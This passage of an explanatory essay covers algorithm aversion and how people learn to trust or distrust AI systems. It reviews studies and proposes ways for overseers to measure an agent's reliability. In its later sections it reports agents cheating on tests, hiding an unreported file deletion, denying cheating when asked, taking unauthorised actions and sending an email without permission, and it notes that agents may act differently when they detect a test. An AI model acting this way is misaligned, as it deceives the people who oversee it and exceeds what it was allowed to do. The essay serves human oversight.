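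Repetition can nevertheless produce something like the hot stove effect if people stop reading. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), a clinician described reading an alert the first time and afterwards assuming, "I just know that this is not relevant to me". Clinicians who do this learn nothing from later alerts, even though the alerts still appear on the screen. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that matter. Some of the clinicians interviewed for the first study broke the habit when they changed roles or made an error. The errors gave them evidence that they had stopped getting from the alerts.

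To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have to judge the alert separately from the doctor's response, as Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) set out to do in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*. Researchers would then need to follow individual doctors to see whether those who had received the largest number of irrelevant alerts went on to dismiss the largest number of relevant ones.

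### AI for breast-cancer screening

Radiologists who check mammograms with AI are closer to the accounts reviewer's position. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 119 radiologists at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each woman's images, and each chose whether to use the AI for that examination. At least one of them used it for 260,739 of the 461,818 women.

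The AI could alert a radiologist who had judged suspicious images to be normal. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts. They accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected the other 1,156. Further examinations could show whether an accepted alert was right, but a radiologist who rejected an alert would usually learn nothing more unless the other radiologist had concerns or a cancer came to light later. If one in fifty of the rejected alerts was right, the radiologists dismissed about 23 cancers.

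Radiologists could also override the AI when it labelled images as normal. They did so in 8,032 cases, and a group of radiologists then discussed the images. As a result, 1,905 women returned for more tests and 20 were diagnosed with cancer. That is about 1 in 95 of the women who returned, compared with about 1 in 7 of all the women who returned for tests in the AI group. Overriding the AI therefore found cancers that it would have missed, but it took many more tests to find each one.

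The radiologists' freedom to choose also made it harder to measure the AI's benefit. They used it more often on examinations that it would label as normal, so the two groups of women were not directly comparable. Eisemann and colleagues weighted the examinations to balance the groups by radiologist and by the AI's assessment. After this adjustment, radiologists detected 17.6% more cancers in the AI group, without recalling more women for tests. Weighting can balance only recorded differences, whereas the random choice of stores in the car-parts experiment should also balance unrecorded ones.

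These records could provide a strong test of the sampling account. Of the alerts that radiologists accepted, 873 did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. Researchers could check whether radiologists used the AI less after such a false alarm, and whether those who cut back most took longest to return to it. A screening site could then send randomly chosen radiologists regular reports on the alerts they had rejected and the examinations they had read without the AI.

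### After a bad experience

Lin's study of insulin doses comes closest to a real-life test of how people respond to an algorithm's mistakes. Patients used the algorithm less after it made a mistake, but this drop was smaller than the rise in use after they made one themselves. In a laboratory experiment by Lin, people's reactions favoured human judgement in one-off decisions and the algorithm in repeated ones.

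A patient's own mistakes can lead them back to using the system, whereas the accounts reviewer knew their own accuracy from the start and so learned nothing from their errors. Suppose instead that the reviewer's use of the system falls by a fixed amount after each of its errors and rises by the same amount after each of their own. With the same error rates as before, 10% for the system and 25% for the reviewer, the two effects balance when the reviewer uses the system for about 71% of invoices (0.71 × 10% ≈ 0.29 × 25%). If the reviewer's own errors have twice the effect, the balance is at 83%, and the reviewer does not permanently abandon the system in either case.

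This return to the algorithm depends on people noticing their own mistakes. Patients can find out fairly soon whether a dose was wrong by checking their blood sugar, no matter who chose it. A child-protection worker who closes a call may never find out whether that was a mistake, so workers are less likely to return to the algorithm.

According to *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers* (2026), drivers were less likely to follow an algorithm's advice about where to go if it conflicted with their past experience of that place at that time, or with what other drivers were doing. A driver who once waited an hour for a passenger outside a station may avoid it afterwards and distrust an algorithm that recommends it. The hot stove effect would then apply to the station and only indirectly to the algorithm.

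But the drivers may have been right. Algorithms of this kind can optimize for the performance of the whole platform, so the location they recommend may not be best for a particular driver. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what the drivers would have earned at the places they refused to go.

### How the cases compare

None of these cases passes all three tests, so none is classified as "fits the sampling account". Most of the researchers were studying other questions, and those who measured the losses from overrides most carefully did not track how individual users' trust changed.

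| Case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spare-parts forecasts | Fits a rival: useful knowledge | Merchants' changes raised profit. |
| Supermarket orders | Fits a rival: different goals or a poor system | Managers changed orders in a consistent way. |
| Zara's sale prices | Fits a rival: habit | Overrides followed managers' old method, although missing outcomes may have helped it last. |
| Tapestry's stock allocation | Fits a rival: confidence in one's own diagnosis | Staff overruled the algorithm more when they could inspect it. |
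| Child-protection calls | Fits a rival: justified correction | Workers overrode wrong scores more often than correct ones. |
| Appropriate overrides of hospital alerts | Fits a rival: justified learning | Many alerts were false or irrelevant. |
| Inappropriate overrides of hospital alerts | Cannot tell | Overload, repetition, rare harm or unread alerts could each explain them. |
| Car-parts removals | Cannot tell | The experiment measured the cost of overrides, not their cause. |
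| Mammograms | Cannot tell | Rejected alerts rarely get a follow-up, but nobody has linked false alarms to later use. |
| Insulin doses | Cannot tell | Use fell after the algorithm's mistakes, but patients' own mistakes raised it by more. |
| Ridesharing advice | Cannot tell | Drivers relied on their experience of places, which may have been right. |

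## What does this predict for people who oversee AI agents?

Most of the evidence so far comes from systems that give advice and leave the action to a person. An AI agent acts on its own, often many times between instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions, and sometimes more than a hundred. Few overseers can follow every action, so what they learn about an agent depends on how they supervise it.

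### What each way of supervising reveals

People supervise agents in four main ways, and many people combine them.

| Method | What the overseer learns while trusting the agent | What the overseer learns after losing trust |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | What the agent proposes and how the approved actions turn out | What it proposes, but not how the refused actions would have turned out |
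| Reviewing finished work | The result, and any faults the review catches | Nothing about work they no longer assign |
| Checking a sample of runs | A fair estimate of how often it fails, if they choose runs at random and can judge them | Less, unless they check a larger share of the remaining runs |
| Stepping in when something looks wrong | Only the failures that show | More if they watch more closely, nothing if they stop using it |

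Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). This keeps a doubtful overseer informed, because they see the agent's proposals even when they refuse them. But approval can become a reflex, and someone who approves proposals without reading them learns little. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports an approval rate of 93%.

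Software now approves some agent actions. At Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, a classifier reviews actions that existing permissions don't cover. It blocks about 4% of them and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can try something safer. Only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user. The interruptions mostly concern actions that looked risky, so an overseer who judged the agent by them would think its ordinary work is worse than it is.

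A reviewer of finished work depends on what the agent hands over. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research and found that 83% came with public code, but only 38% with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Without such records, a reviewer may not be able to tell whether a result was the first attempt or the best of fifty.

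Passing tests are also weak evidence that an agent did the work honestly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round. A reviewer who looked only at the test results would count the cheaters' work as a success.

Sampling avoids some of these problems if the overseer examines each chosen run closely, but the number of checks can still fall when the overseer uses the agent less. An overseer who checks one in twenty of an agent's 200 weekly runs gets ten results a week. If they cut the agent to 20 weekly runs after a failure and keep checking at the same rate, they get one result a week.

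### What should happen after an agent fails

If the learning models apply to agents, early failures should reduce reliance more than late ones. An overseer who followed the accounts reviewer's rule would drop an agent that failed its first task, but would keep using an agent through six failures in a row if it had first succeeded twenty times. The prediction is weaker for people who mostly remember recent tasks.

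Developers could test this by giving a random group of new users a weaker model for the first week, then switching them to the model everyone else has. If the prediction is right, months later that group should still be using the agent less than other users, even though it now works equally well for both groups.

Distrust should also last longest where trials are rare or costly. The accounts reviewer needed five more results on average to return to a 90% system that had failed on its first invoice. An overseer who retries an agent on one task in ten would need 50 tasks to get five results. That is ten weeks for a bug fix that comes up every working day, and more than four years for a monthly report.

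Trying out an agent is riskier when the overseer can't undo what it does. A programmer can let an agent change a copy of the code and then discard the copy, but an email to a client can't be taken back. Irreversible actions seem to be uncommon. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible. Distrust may therefore last longest for a small, though possibly important, part of what agents do.

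People will probably keep their impressions of an old model after a better one arrives. New models appear quickly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests, has reports on five new models from OpenAI and Google dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. Someone who gave up on an agent that summer may still be judging it by a model it no longer uses.

Suppose an agent gets 30 of its first 50 tasks right, and an update then raises its accuracy from 60% to 90%. After another 50 tasks, an overseer whose employer requires them to keep using the agent will have seen an overall success rate of 75% on average, while one who stopped using it before the update will still have seen only 60%. This prediction is strongest for people who don't follow releases. A developer could test it by counting how many former users return after a new model comes out, and how many of those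 stay.

Distrust should fade, or even turn into overtrust, when it leads overseers to check an agent more instead of using it less. This follows from Denrell's theorem about learners who gather more evidence after a bad start. Agents offer many settings between full freedom and no use, so an overseer who is alarmed by an error can start approving every action and still give the agent the same work. Among people who have seen similar failures, those who tightened the agent's permissions should regain trust sooner than those who stopped using the agent.

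### When people have to keep using the agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how 36 people checked a coding agent's work. Each person completed six short Python tasks. On two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. On two others, its error made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. On the remaining two, it left a silent defect, an error that the checks did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

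Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was 4.30 for the defects they fixed in the first round and 4.12 for those they missed. Detection rates varied far more, from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more to check the code than run the required checks, but in 23 of those the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

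Overseers who check like this will overrate an agent that makes silent errors. If an agent makes a silent error in 20% of tasks and the overseer notices 40% of those errors, the agent will appear to be right on 92% of tasks when it is actually right on 80%.

A visible failure made participants more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

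Seeing how their solutions had really performed seems to have helped participants more. They saw these results after three tasks. In the next three, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, though practice may explain part of the improvement. Their confidence did not become a better guide to whether a solution was good.

The study found no sign of lasting distrust, but participants had to use the agent on every task. After a failure, they could check its work more but couldn't stop using it. The result is consistent with the prediction that distrust fades under these conditions, but it doesn't show what people would do if they could go back to writing the code themselves.

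AI agents that check each other's work have also been slow to regain trust after a failure. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) put three copies of a language model in a survival game with a scripted teammate whose puzzle they could pay to check. When the teammate was always right, four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. After the teammate failed, they regained trust more slowly than they had first formed it, and two failures close together had a longer effect than two far apart. This resembles human distrust but isn't evidence about people. The cause is probably different too, since suspicious agents in the game checked more and so had more chances to learn.

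### An email that nobody could take back

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students delegated five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages from a user's computer. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve actions first |
|---|---|---|---|
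| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email reached another person, and nobody could unsend it. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent it without asking. The assignment check had higher stakes, but the students could look at the agent's answer before acting on it, and they trusted the agent almost as much as on the easy tasks. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone did not cause the loss of trust, and suggest that the students lost trust because the action was both irreversible and visible to others.

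The students' reaction is called delegation regret, which means accepting the quality of the work but regretting that the agent acted without permission. One student had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have stopped for a review. In the learning models, outcomes are either good or bad, and an overseer may count an unauthorised action as bad even if it succeeds. An agent could therefore do every task correctly and still be given less work.

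Poor work may also have contributed to the low trust, because the students rated the email lowest for success as well as for trust. All of them did the tasks in the same order, and they used a version of the agent that sent emails without showing a draft. A different agent might not have caused the same reaction.

Trust was back at 3.95 on the next task. The students seem to have judged the agent one function at a time, which Lee and See would call high functional specificity. But nobody had a second email to send, so the study can't show how long they would have avoided using the agent for email. The learning models predict a long time, because another trial would mean sending another real message. Nine of the 20 said afterwards that they would use the agent only for low-risk personal tasks. They would then learn a lot about how it plans schedules without learning how it writes to professors.

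### Users who stayed and users who left

Anthropic's usage data suggest that people trust an agent more as they gain experience. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. People can interrupt an agent without doubting it. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to give the agent missing technical information or a correction, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If this interpretation is right, experienced users keep watching the agent's work and can notice when their opinion of the agent is wrong.

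But usage logs stop recording people when they leave. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new users always let the agent run freely and the other 800 never do. If 500 of the 800 quit before their 750th session and everyone else stays, the share of remaining users who let it run freely rises from 20% to 40%, even though nobody has changed how they use it.

The real figures probably reflect both growing trust and doubters leaving. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. That group can't include people who gave up after a bad first week. Settings may also affect the figures, since new users start with manual approval and some may take a while to turn it off.

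The same study contains indirect evidence about outdated impressions. Between October 2025 and January 2026, Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, but jumps would have been likely if most users had revised their opinions with each new model release. Slow-changing opinions could explain this, but so could gradual product improvements or more ambitious tasks. The data also exclude people who had stopped using Claude Code, who would have the most outdated opinions.

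Anthropic's study of expertise comes closer to measuring how often people give up. It counts a session as abandoned if the session ran into trouble, failed and produced no code. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Anthropic classified people as novices by how well they understood the task, so a novice could have used the agent for months.

This evidence covers only individual sessions, and someone who abandons one may return the next morning. Novices may also have good reason to leave. Only 15% of their sessions ended in success confirmed by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. An agent that is reliable for an expert can be unreliable for a beginner who gives less precise instructions.

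To find out whether users who stopped using an agent were mistaken, a developer would have to learn how the agent would have performed for them. It could offer a random group of these users a reward for doing ten more tasks with the agent, then compare the results with what they had expected. If the agent did much better than they expected and many of them kept using it, the information they missed by leaving would be a good explanation of why they had stayed away.

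### When distrust is right

The strongest objection to applying the hot stove effect to agents is that many people who stop using an agent may have judged it correctly. Gray Swan measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, this rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

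When agents differ this much, a single bad outcome can be strong evidence. Suppose an overseer thinks that an unfamiliar agent is equally likely to cheat at the lowest or the highest of these rates. If they catch it cheating on the first run, the chance that it is the worse one is

0.628 / (0.628 + 0.008) = 98.7%.

If the two possible rates had been Gray Swan's figures for two newer Google models, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the chance would be only 70%. So how much one failure should lower an overseer's opinion of an agent depends on how much the available agents differ in their failure rates.

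Some agents also conceal what they have done. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. A long record of apparent successes should reassure an overseer less if some of them may be hidden failures.

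An overseer who catches one agent cheating can reasonably distrust the others that work with it. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

A success rate also counts every failure equally, although some are far worse than others. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated 3.4% of the incidents as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and 17.1% as significant. The reports are unverified, and we don't know how many tasks went well for each one, so we can't use them to estimate how often severe harm occurs. They suggest that most complaints concern minor problems and a few concern very serious ones.

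A small risk of grave failure can justify giving up an agent that nearly always succeeds. Suppose an agent saves 20 minutes on each successful task, but a grave failure, such as deleting the only copy of a database, costs 500 hours, or 30,000 minutes. The break-even rate is

20 / (20 + 30,000),

or about one grave failure in 1,500 tasks. An agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time and fails gravely on the rest would lose about ten minutes per task on average (0.999 × 20 − 0.001 × 30,000). An overseer who stopped using it would be right to, even if they made ordinary mistakes on a quarter of tasks when working alone.

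As with the hospital alerts, experience is a poor guide to rare harm. About 61% of overseers would see no grave failure from this agent in 500 tasks. An overseer would need to see about 4,500 tasks without a grave failure to be 95% confident that the rate of such failures was below break-even. Few people will observe that many tasks themselves, so caution about irreversible actions can be reasonable even after a long run of successes.

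This objection explains why people withdraw better than it explains how widely or how long they do so. An agent that deletes a database should lose permission to delete things, but it could still search files or draft reports. A justified opinion can also become outdated. Someone who stopped using an agent when it ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash would have had good reason to, but that reason would be much weaker if it now ran on Gemini 4 Neon. Someone reading a usage log can't tell this person from one who left a good agent after an unlucky start, because both have stopped using the agent.

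### What each mistake costs

Suppose an overseer has 500 tasks a year. A good agent would save 20 minutes per task compared with working alone, and a poor one would add 40 minutes of repairs. The table also includes the agent that fails seriously once in 1,000 tasks.

| Mistake | Average loss over the year |
|---|---|
| Avoiding the good agent all year | 167 hours |
| Trusting the poor agent for ten tasks, until its failures become obvious | 7 hours |
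| Trusting the poor agent all year because its failures stay hidden | 333 hours |
| Trusting the agent with rare grave failures all year | 84 hours, with a 39% chance of at least one 500-hour loss |

Trusting the poor agent (overtrust) causes twice as much loss per task as avoiding the good one (undertrust), but it causes more loss in total only if it lasts for more than 250 tasks. Overtrust ends long before that when failures are easy to see, so undertrust does more damage in those cases. Overtrust can do more damage if failures stay hidden, as most of the silent defects did in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

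An overseer can use the same figures to decide whether to keep testing an agent after a failure. If good agents are right 90% of the time, poor ones 60%, and both are equally common, one failure leaves a 20% chance that the agent is good, as it did for the thousand reviewers. Ten more tasks would lose 280 minutes on average (10 × (0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 20)). If the overseer could tell from those ten tasks which kind of agent it was, they would have a 20% chance of saving 20 minutes on each of the other 490, or 1,960 minutes on average. This exceeds the expected loss, so they should keep testing even though the agent is probably poor.

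If the overseer had instead caught the agent cheating in the way described above, the chance that the agent was good would be only 1.3%. With the same amounts of time at stake per task, the overseer would lose about 390 minutes on average over ten more tasks and gain about 120, so they should stop.

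## How can overseers learn an AI's reliability without trusting it blindly?

Giving an agent that has failed more real tasks risks more failures. There are usually less risky ways to find out how reliable a system is. Most of them ensure that how much the overseer learns about a system doesn't depend on their opinion of it. The others keep the overseer from judging the system on just a few early results.

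### Running the AI alongside the person

An employer can run the AI on the same cases as the person, without acting on its answers, and score both. Engineers call this shadow mode. If the invoice system had also assessed the fifty invoices that the accounts reviewer checked by hand, the department would have had fifty results without risking a payment. Shadow mode costs least just after an overseer loses trust, because they are already doing the work by hand. While the overseer still relies on the system, the employer has to pay someone to repeat its work.

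The department doesn't have to check all fifty invoices. If the reviewer is right 75% of the time, the system is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 15 of the fifty:

50 × (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9) = 15.

When the only possible verdicts are "pay" and "don't pay", exactly one side is right in each disagreement. The system has a 98% chance of being right in most of the 15 disagreements, so checking those is usually enough to find out which side is better. It won't show how good either side is, because nobody checks the invoices that both got wrong.

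The reviewer should decide before seeing the system's verdict, which could otherwise influence them. Someone else should then check the disagreements without knowing which verdict came from the system.

Showing the verdict without an argument for it also helps. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the last advice was always wrong. An assistant that argued for it in conversation persuaded 42% of participants, while a one-line message giving only the answer persuaded 17%. People could still learn how reliable the assistant was from one-line messages. Among those who found out the truth each time, 25% accepted the last answer after four correct messages and 6% after four wrong ones.

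Sometimes an overseer sees a verdict but doesn't learn whether it was right. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of this problem in laboratory testing, credit, child welfare, hiring and policing. A lender can learn some of the missing outcomes by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and accepting the losses. A child-protection agency can't do the equivalent, because it would have to ignore a random sample of serious calls. In such cases, seeing every verdict may not be enough to recognise a better machine, as in the biopsy model.

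Agents are often hard to score. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People who read its step-by-step record missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. An overseer who scores an agent from that record will overrate it, so it is better to check the result against something independent, such as whether the accounts balance.

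### Choosing which cases to check

An overseer who checks a fixed share of an agent's work will check fewer results when they use the agent less. Checking a fixed number, such as ten results a week, avoids this. If the agent does only four real tasks that week, the other six can come from tasks it repeats in shadow mode.

The sample should include advice that the overseer would have rejected. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the same problem in an AI system where one component scores possible actions and another carries out the promising ones. If the first component wrongly gives an action a low score, the action never runs, so the score never improves. The paper's remedy is to test some of the rejected actions at a known rate that doesn't depend on the scores.

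Auditors often check only the cases an AI has flagged. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) criticises this practice in research that uses AI to label data. When the language model Qwen labelled a set of LinkedIn job postings, it missed about 22 postings for every one it flagged wrongly. The misses accounted for 91% of the bias in the researchers' estimate, with a wide uncertainty range (58% to 99%). Similarly, a department that checked only the invoices its system had queried would never find the double payments the system had approved. But in another test, where false alarms were common, the flagged records needed more checking than the unflagged ones. An audit should therefore start with a sample of both flagged and unflagged cases.

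Random checking doesn't have to give every case the same chance. Imagine that 80 of 100 invoices look easy and the system gets 95% of them right, while the other 20 look hard and it gets 70% right. Its overall accuracy is 90%. A reviewer who checks all the hard invoices and one in ten of the easy ones will see about 21.6 correct verdicts out of 28, or 77%, which is barely above the reviewer's own accuracy. To correct this, the reviewer divides each result by its chance of being in the sample, so that each easy invoice counts ten times:

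(14 + 10 × 7.6) / 100 = 90%.

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that if auditors choose cases by score and don't make this correction, the average of their results can settle on a wrong value no matter how many cases they check.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends concentrating human attention before actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when other people would be affected. This is good advice for preventing harm, but an overseer who reviews only those actions learns little about the agent's ordinary work. To prevent harm and also judge reliability, the overseer needs to review the risky actions beforehand and check a small random sample of the rest.

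Either kind of checking takes time, and people tend to skip it when it takes too long. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), participants in one experiment engaged more with an AI's output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious.

### Setting a date for the next test

A retest on a fixed date, or after every update, doesn't depend on the overseer becoming curious about a system they dislike. It is often worth doing even when improvement is unlikely. If a reviewer working alone is right 75% of the time and the system is still right only 60% of the time, giving the system 20 real tasks adds three errors on average. If an update has raised the system's accuracy to 90% and there are 500 more tasks before the next update, discovering the improvement prevents about 75 errors. Even if the chance of such an improvement is only one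 in twenty, the retest prevents more errors than it causes on average, provided the overseer keeps scoring the system afterwards.

Retests matter just as much for overseers who trust a system. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos with the help of an AI, which the researchers secretly replaced with a deceptive one in the last round. Participants generally accepted its answers, and accuracy fell to around 20% among those who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video.

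Overseers should also retest a system even when they haven't noticed a change in it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who can do a task themselves, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. When checking takes a lot of time or effort, a small change in the AI's ability can make a worker switch abruptly between these options. An update that makes a system slightly better could therefore lead workers to stop the checking that would have caught a later decline.

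### Using other people's results

Twenty reviewers who each try a system once and share a record can collect as many results as one reviewer who tries it 20 times, but sharing isn't enough by itself. In the earlier example, ten reviewers who shared one record from the start had a one-in-three chance of all giving up on a good system, because nobody had agreed to continue after a bad start.

A shared record can also mislead someone whose work is unusual. Say the system handles 95% of domestic invoices correctly but only 60% of foreign ones. If nine in ten of the department's invoices are domestic, the record will show about 92% accuracy. A reviewer whose invoices are 80% foreign will get only 67% accuracy from the system, and would do better working alone. Keeping a separate record for each kind of task solves this, but each record then has fewer results.

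The record must also include outcomes. Ding and colleagues point out that a log of which results reviewers accepted and rejected is no evidence that the reviewers could tell good results from bad. A useful entry would give the kind of task, the version of the system, whether the result was right, and how the reviewer came to check it.

### Setting a minimum trial

The accounts reviewer dropped the system as soon as its success rate fell below 75%, which could happen after one invoice. With a minimum trial, the reviewer would agree in advance to judge the system only after a set number of tasks. These figures, calculated for this text, assume the reviewer judges the system once, at the end of the trial, and keeps it if at least 75% of its results were right.

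| Tasks in the trial | Chance of rejecting an advisor that is right 90% of the time | Chance of accepting one that is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1% | 12.6% |
| 40 | 0.15% | 3.5% |
| 100 | Less than 0.001% | 0.12% |

A short trial protects good systems better than it screens out poor ones. This is reasonable if the reviewer keeps scoring the system afterward, because continued use corrects the mistake of accepting a poor one. Even if the reviewer returns to the old rule after 20 tasks, the chance of ever dropping the 90% system falls from one in three to about 2.9%. Of that, 1.1 percentage points come from the end of the trial and 1.8 from later use.

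The trial is less decisive for an advisor close to the standard. One that is right 80% of the time fails the 20-task trial 19.6% of the time and the 100-task trial 8.8% of the time. But a reviewer who rejects it makes only five more errors per hundred tasks.

A minimum trial means the reviewer has to keep a bad system for longer. Unless the trial runs in shadow mode, using the 60% system leads to three more errors than working alone over 20 tasks, and 15 more over 100 tasks. A trial of 20 monthly reports also takes 20 months. For tasks this rare, it makes more sense to test the system on old cases with known answers or to share results with other users.

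### Failures too rare for a short trial

A good success rate in a short trial is little protection against rare, grave failures. Seeing no grave failure in 20 tasks lets an overseer conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 14%. To conclude that it is below 1%, the overseer needs n tasks without a failure, where

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives n = 299, or about 300. If one grave failure occurs along the way, the number rises to about 473.

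For irreversible tasks, a trial of this length could cause the harm it is meant to rule out. If the true rate of grave failures is 1%, 300 real tasks will produce three on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. The overseer should therefore run the trial where mistakes can't do real harm, such as on a copy of the database or a mail server that delivers nothing. Having the agent only draft emails would test what it writes, but not whether it would send a message without asking. Until the trial is complete, a person should approve the final step of any real task.

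Artificial trials can also mislead, because an AI system may behave differently if it detects signs of a test. An agent that never deletes a file on a test server but deletes a file in one of every hundred live tasks will pass a trial of any length. The 300-task figure then applies only to the test server. Checking a random sample of live work after the agent has finished is safer, since the agent can't predict which tasks someone will check.

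A score also can't show why a system failed. Participants in Jones and colleagues' first experiment could tell that an always-wrong assistant was unreliable. But when they rated possible explanations on a seven-point scale, they scored honest mistakes (5.7) almost the same as instructions from someone to mislead them (5.9). The cause matters because honest errors are likely to recur in live work at about the same rate as in testing, while deliberate ones may not.

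### What feedback does to people's reliance

All these remedies work only if people act on better information. The evidence that they do is mixed, and little of it concerns people who have already given up on a good system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also notes that nearly all its experimental evidence on oversight predates agents that work for long periods.

Outcome feedback has the best support. Ahn and colleagues found that it raised reliance on an AI more dependably than explanations did. Berger and colleagues compared the performance of human-AI teams with that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The teams did slightly better in studies with feedback (by 0.12 standard deviations) and slightly worse in studies without it (by 0.17), although neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider in studies that explained the AI's advice, at +0.30 with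 feedback and −0.31 without. These comparisons are between different studies, so something other than feedback could have caused the gap.

Experiments that tried to steer people towards an algorithm have had weaker results. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) asked people which way dots were moving. Participants could ask for help from an algorithm they knew was right 70% of the time. Alone, they were right about 95% of the time on easy pictures and little more than half the time on hard ones, so their best strategy was to ask for help on every hard picture.

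People who had practised on hard pictures asked for help on 40% of them, compared with 30% for people who had practised only on easy ones. Showing people their scores after each block of pictures made no difference overall, but it reduced requests among those who had practised only on easy pictures, from 24% to 15% of all pictures. Liang and colleagues suggest that this group used the scores to track their own improvement instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm.

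In the next experiment, 65 students saw the algorithm's score beside their own. Half of them also read that using the algorithm on the hard pictures was a good strategy. This half asked for help on 56% of the hard pictures, compared with 47% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. An employer who shows an overseer each month how their accuracy compares with the AI's should therefore expect a limited effect at most.

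Feedback can also push people away from good advice. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which participants could use a simple rule that was right 70% of the time to predict which students had won honours. Most participants departed from the rule and scored worse than if they had always followed it. They departed from it more often when they saw the outcomes, perhaps because each failure encouraged them to look for something better.

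Overseers can also come to trust an AI too much, because a good record makes its next error more persuasive, as it did for Jones and colleagues' confident participants. Random checks therefore need to continue after a system has earned trust.

Training people to judge themselves or the AI has had mixed results. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a tutorial on participants' own performance made no overall difference to how well they relied on an AI. It helped those who had overrated themselves but made those who had underrated themselves do worse. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested an exercise in which people looked for an AI's weaknesses. Participants tended to underestimate the AI, and according to the paper, the order of the examples may bias such training. A trial that begins with a system's worst mistakes could also lead people to underestimate it, so trainers should put the cases in random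 order.

### Telling people how accurate a system is

An employer can also give overseers an accuracy figure before they start. Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, found that people used advice more when they were told its accuracy, whether it came from an algorithm, a human expert or a combination of the two. People also used the more accurate sources more often.

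Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, proposes a formula for how people might combine a stated figure with their own experience:

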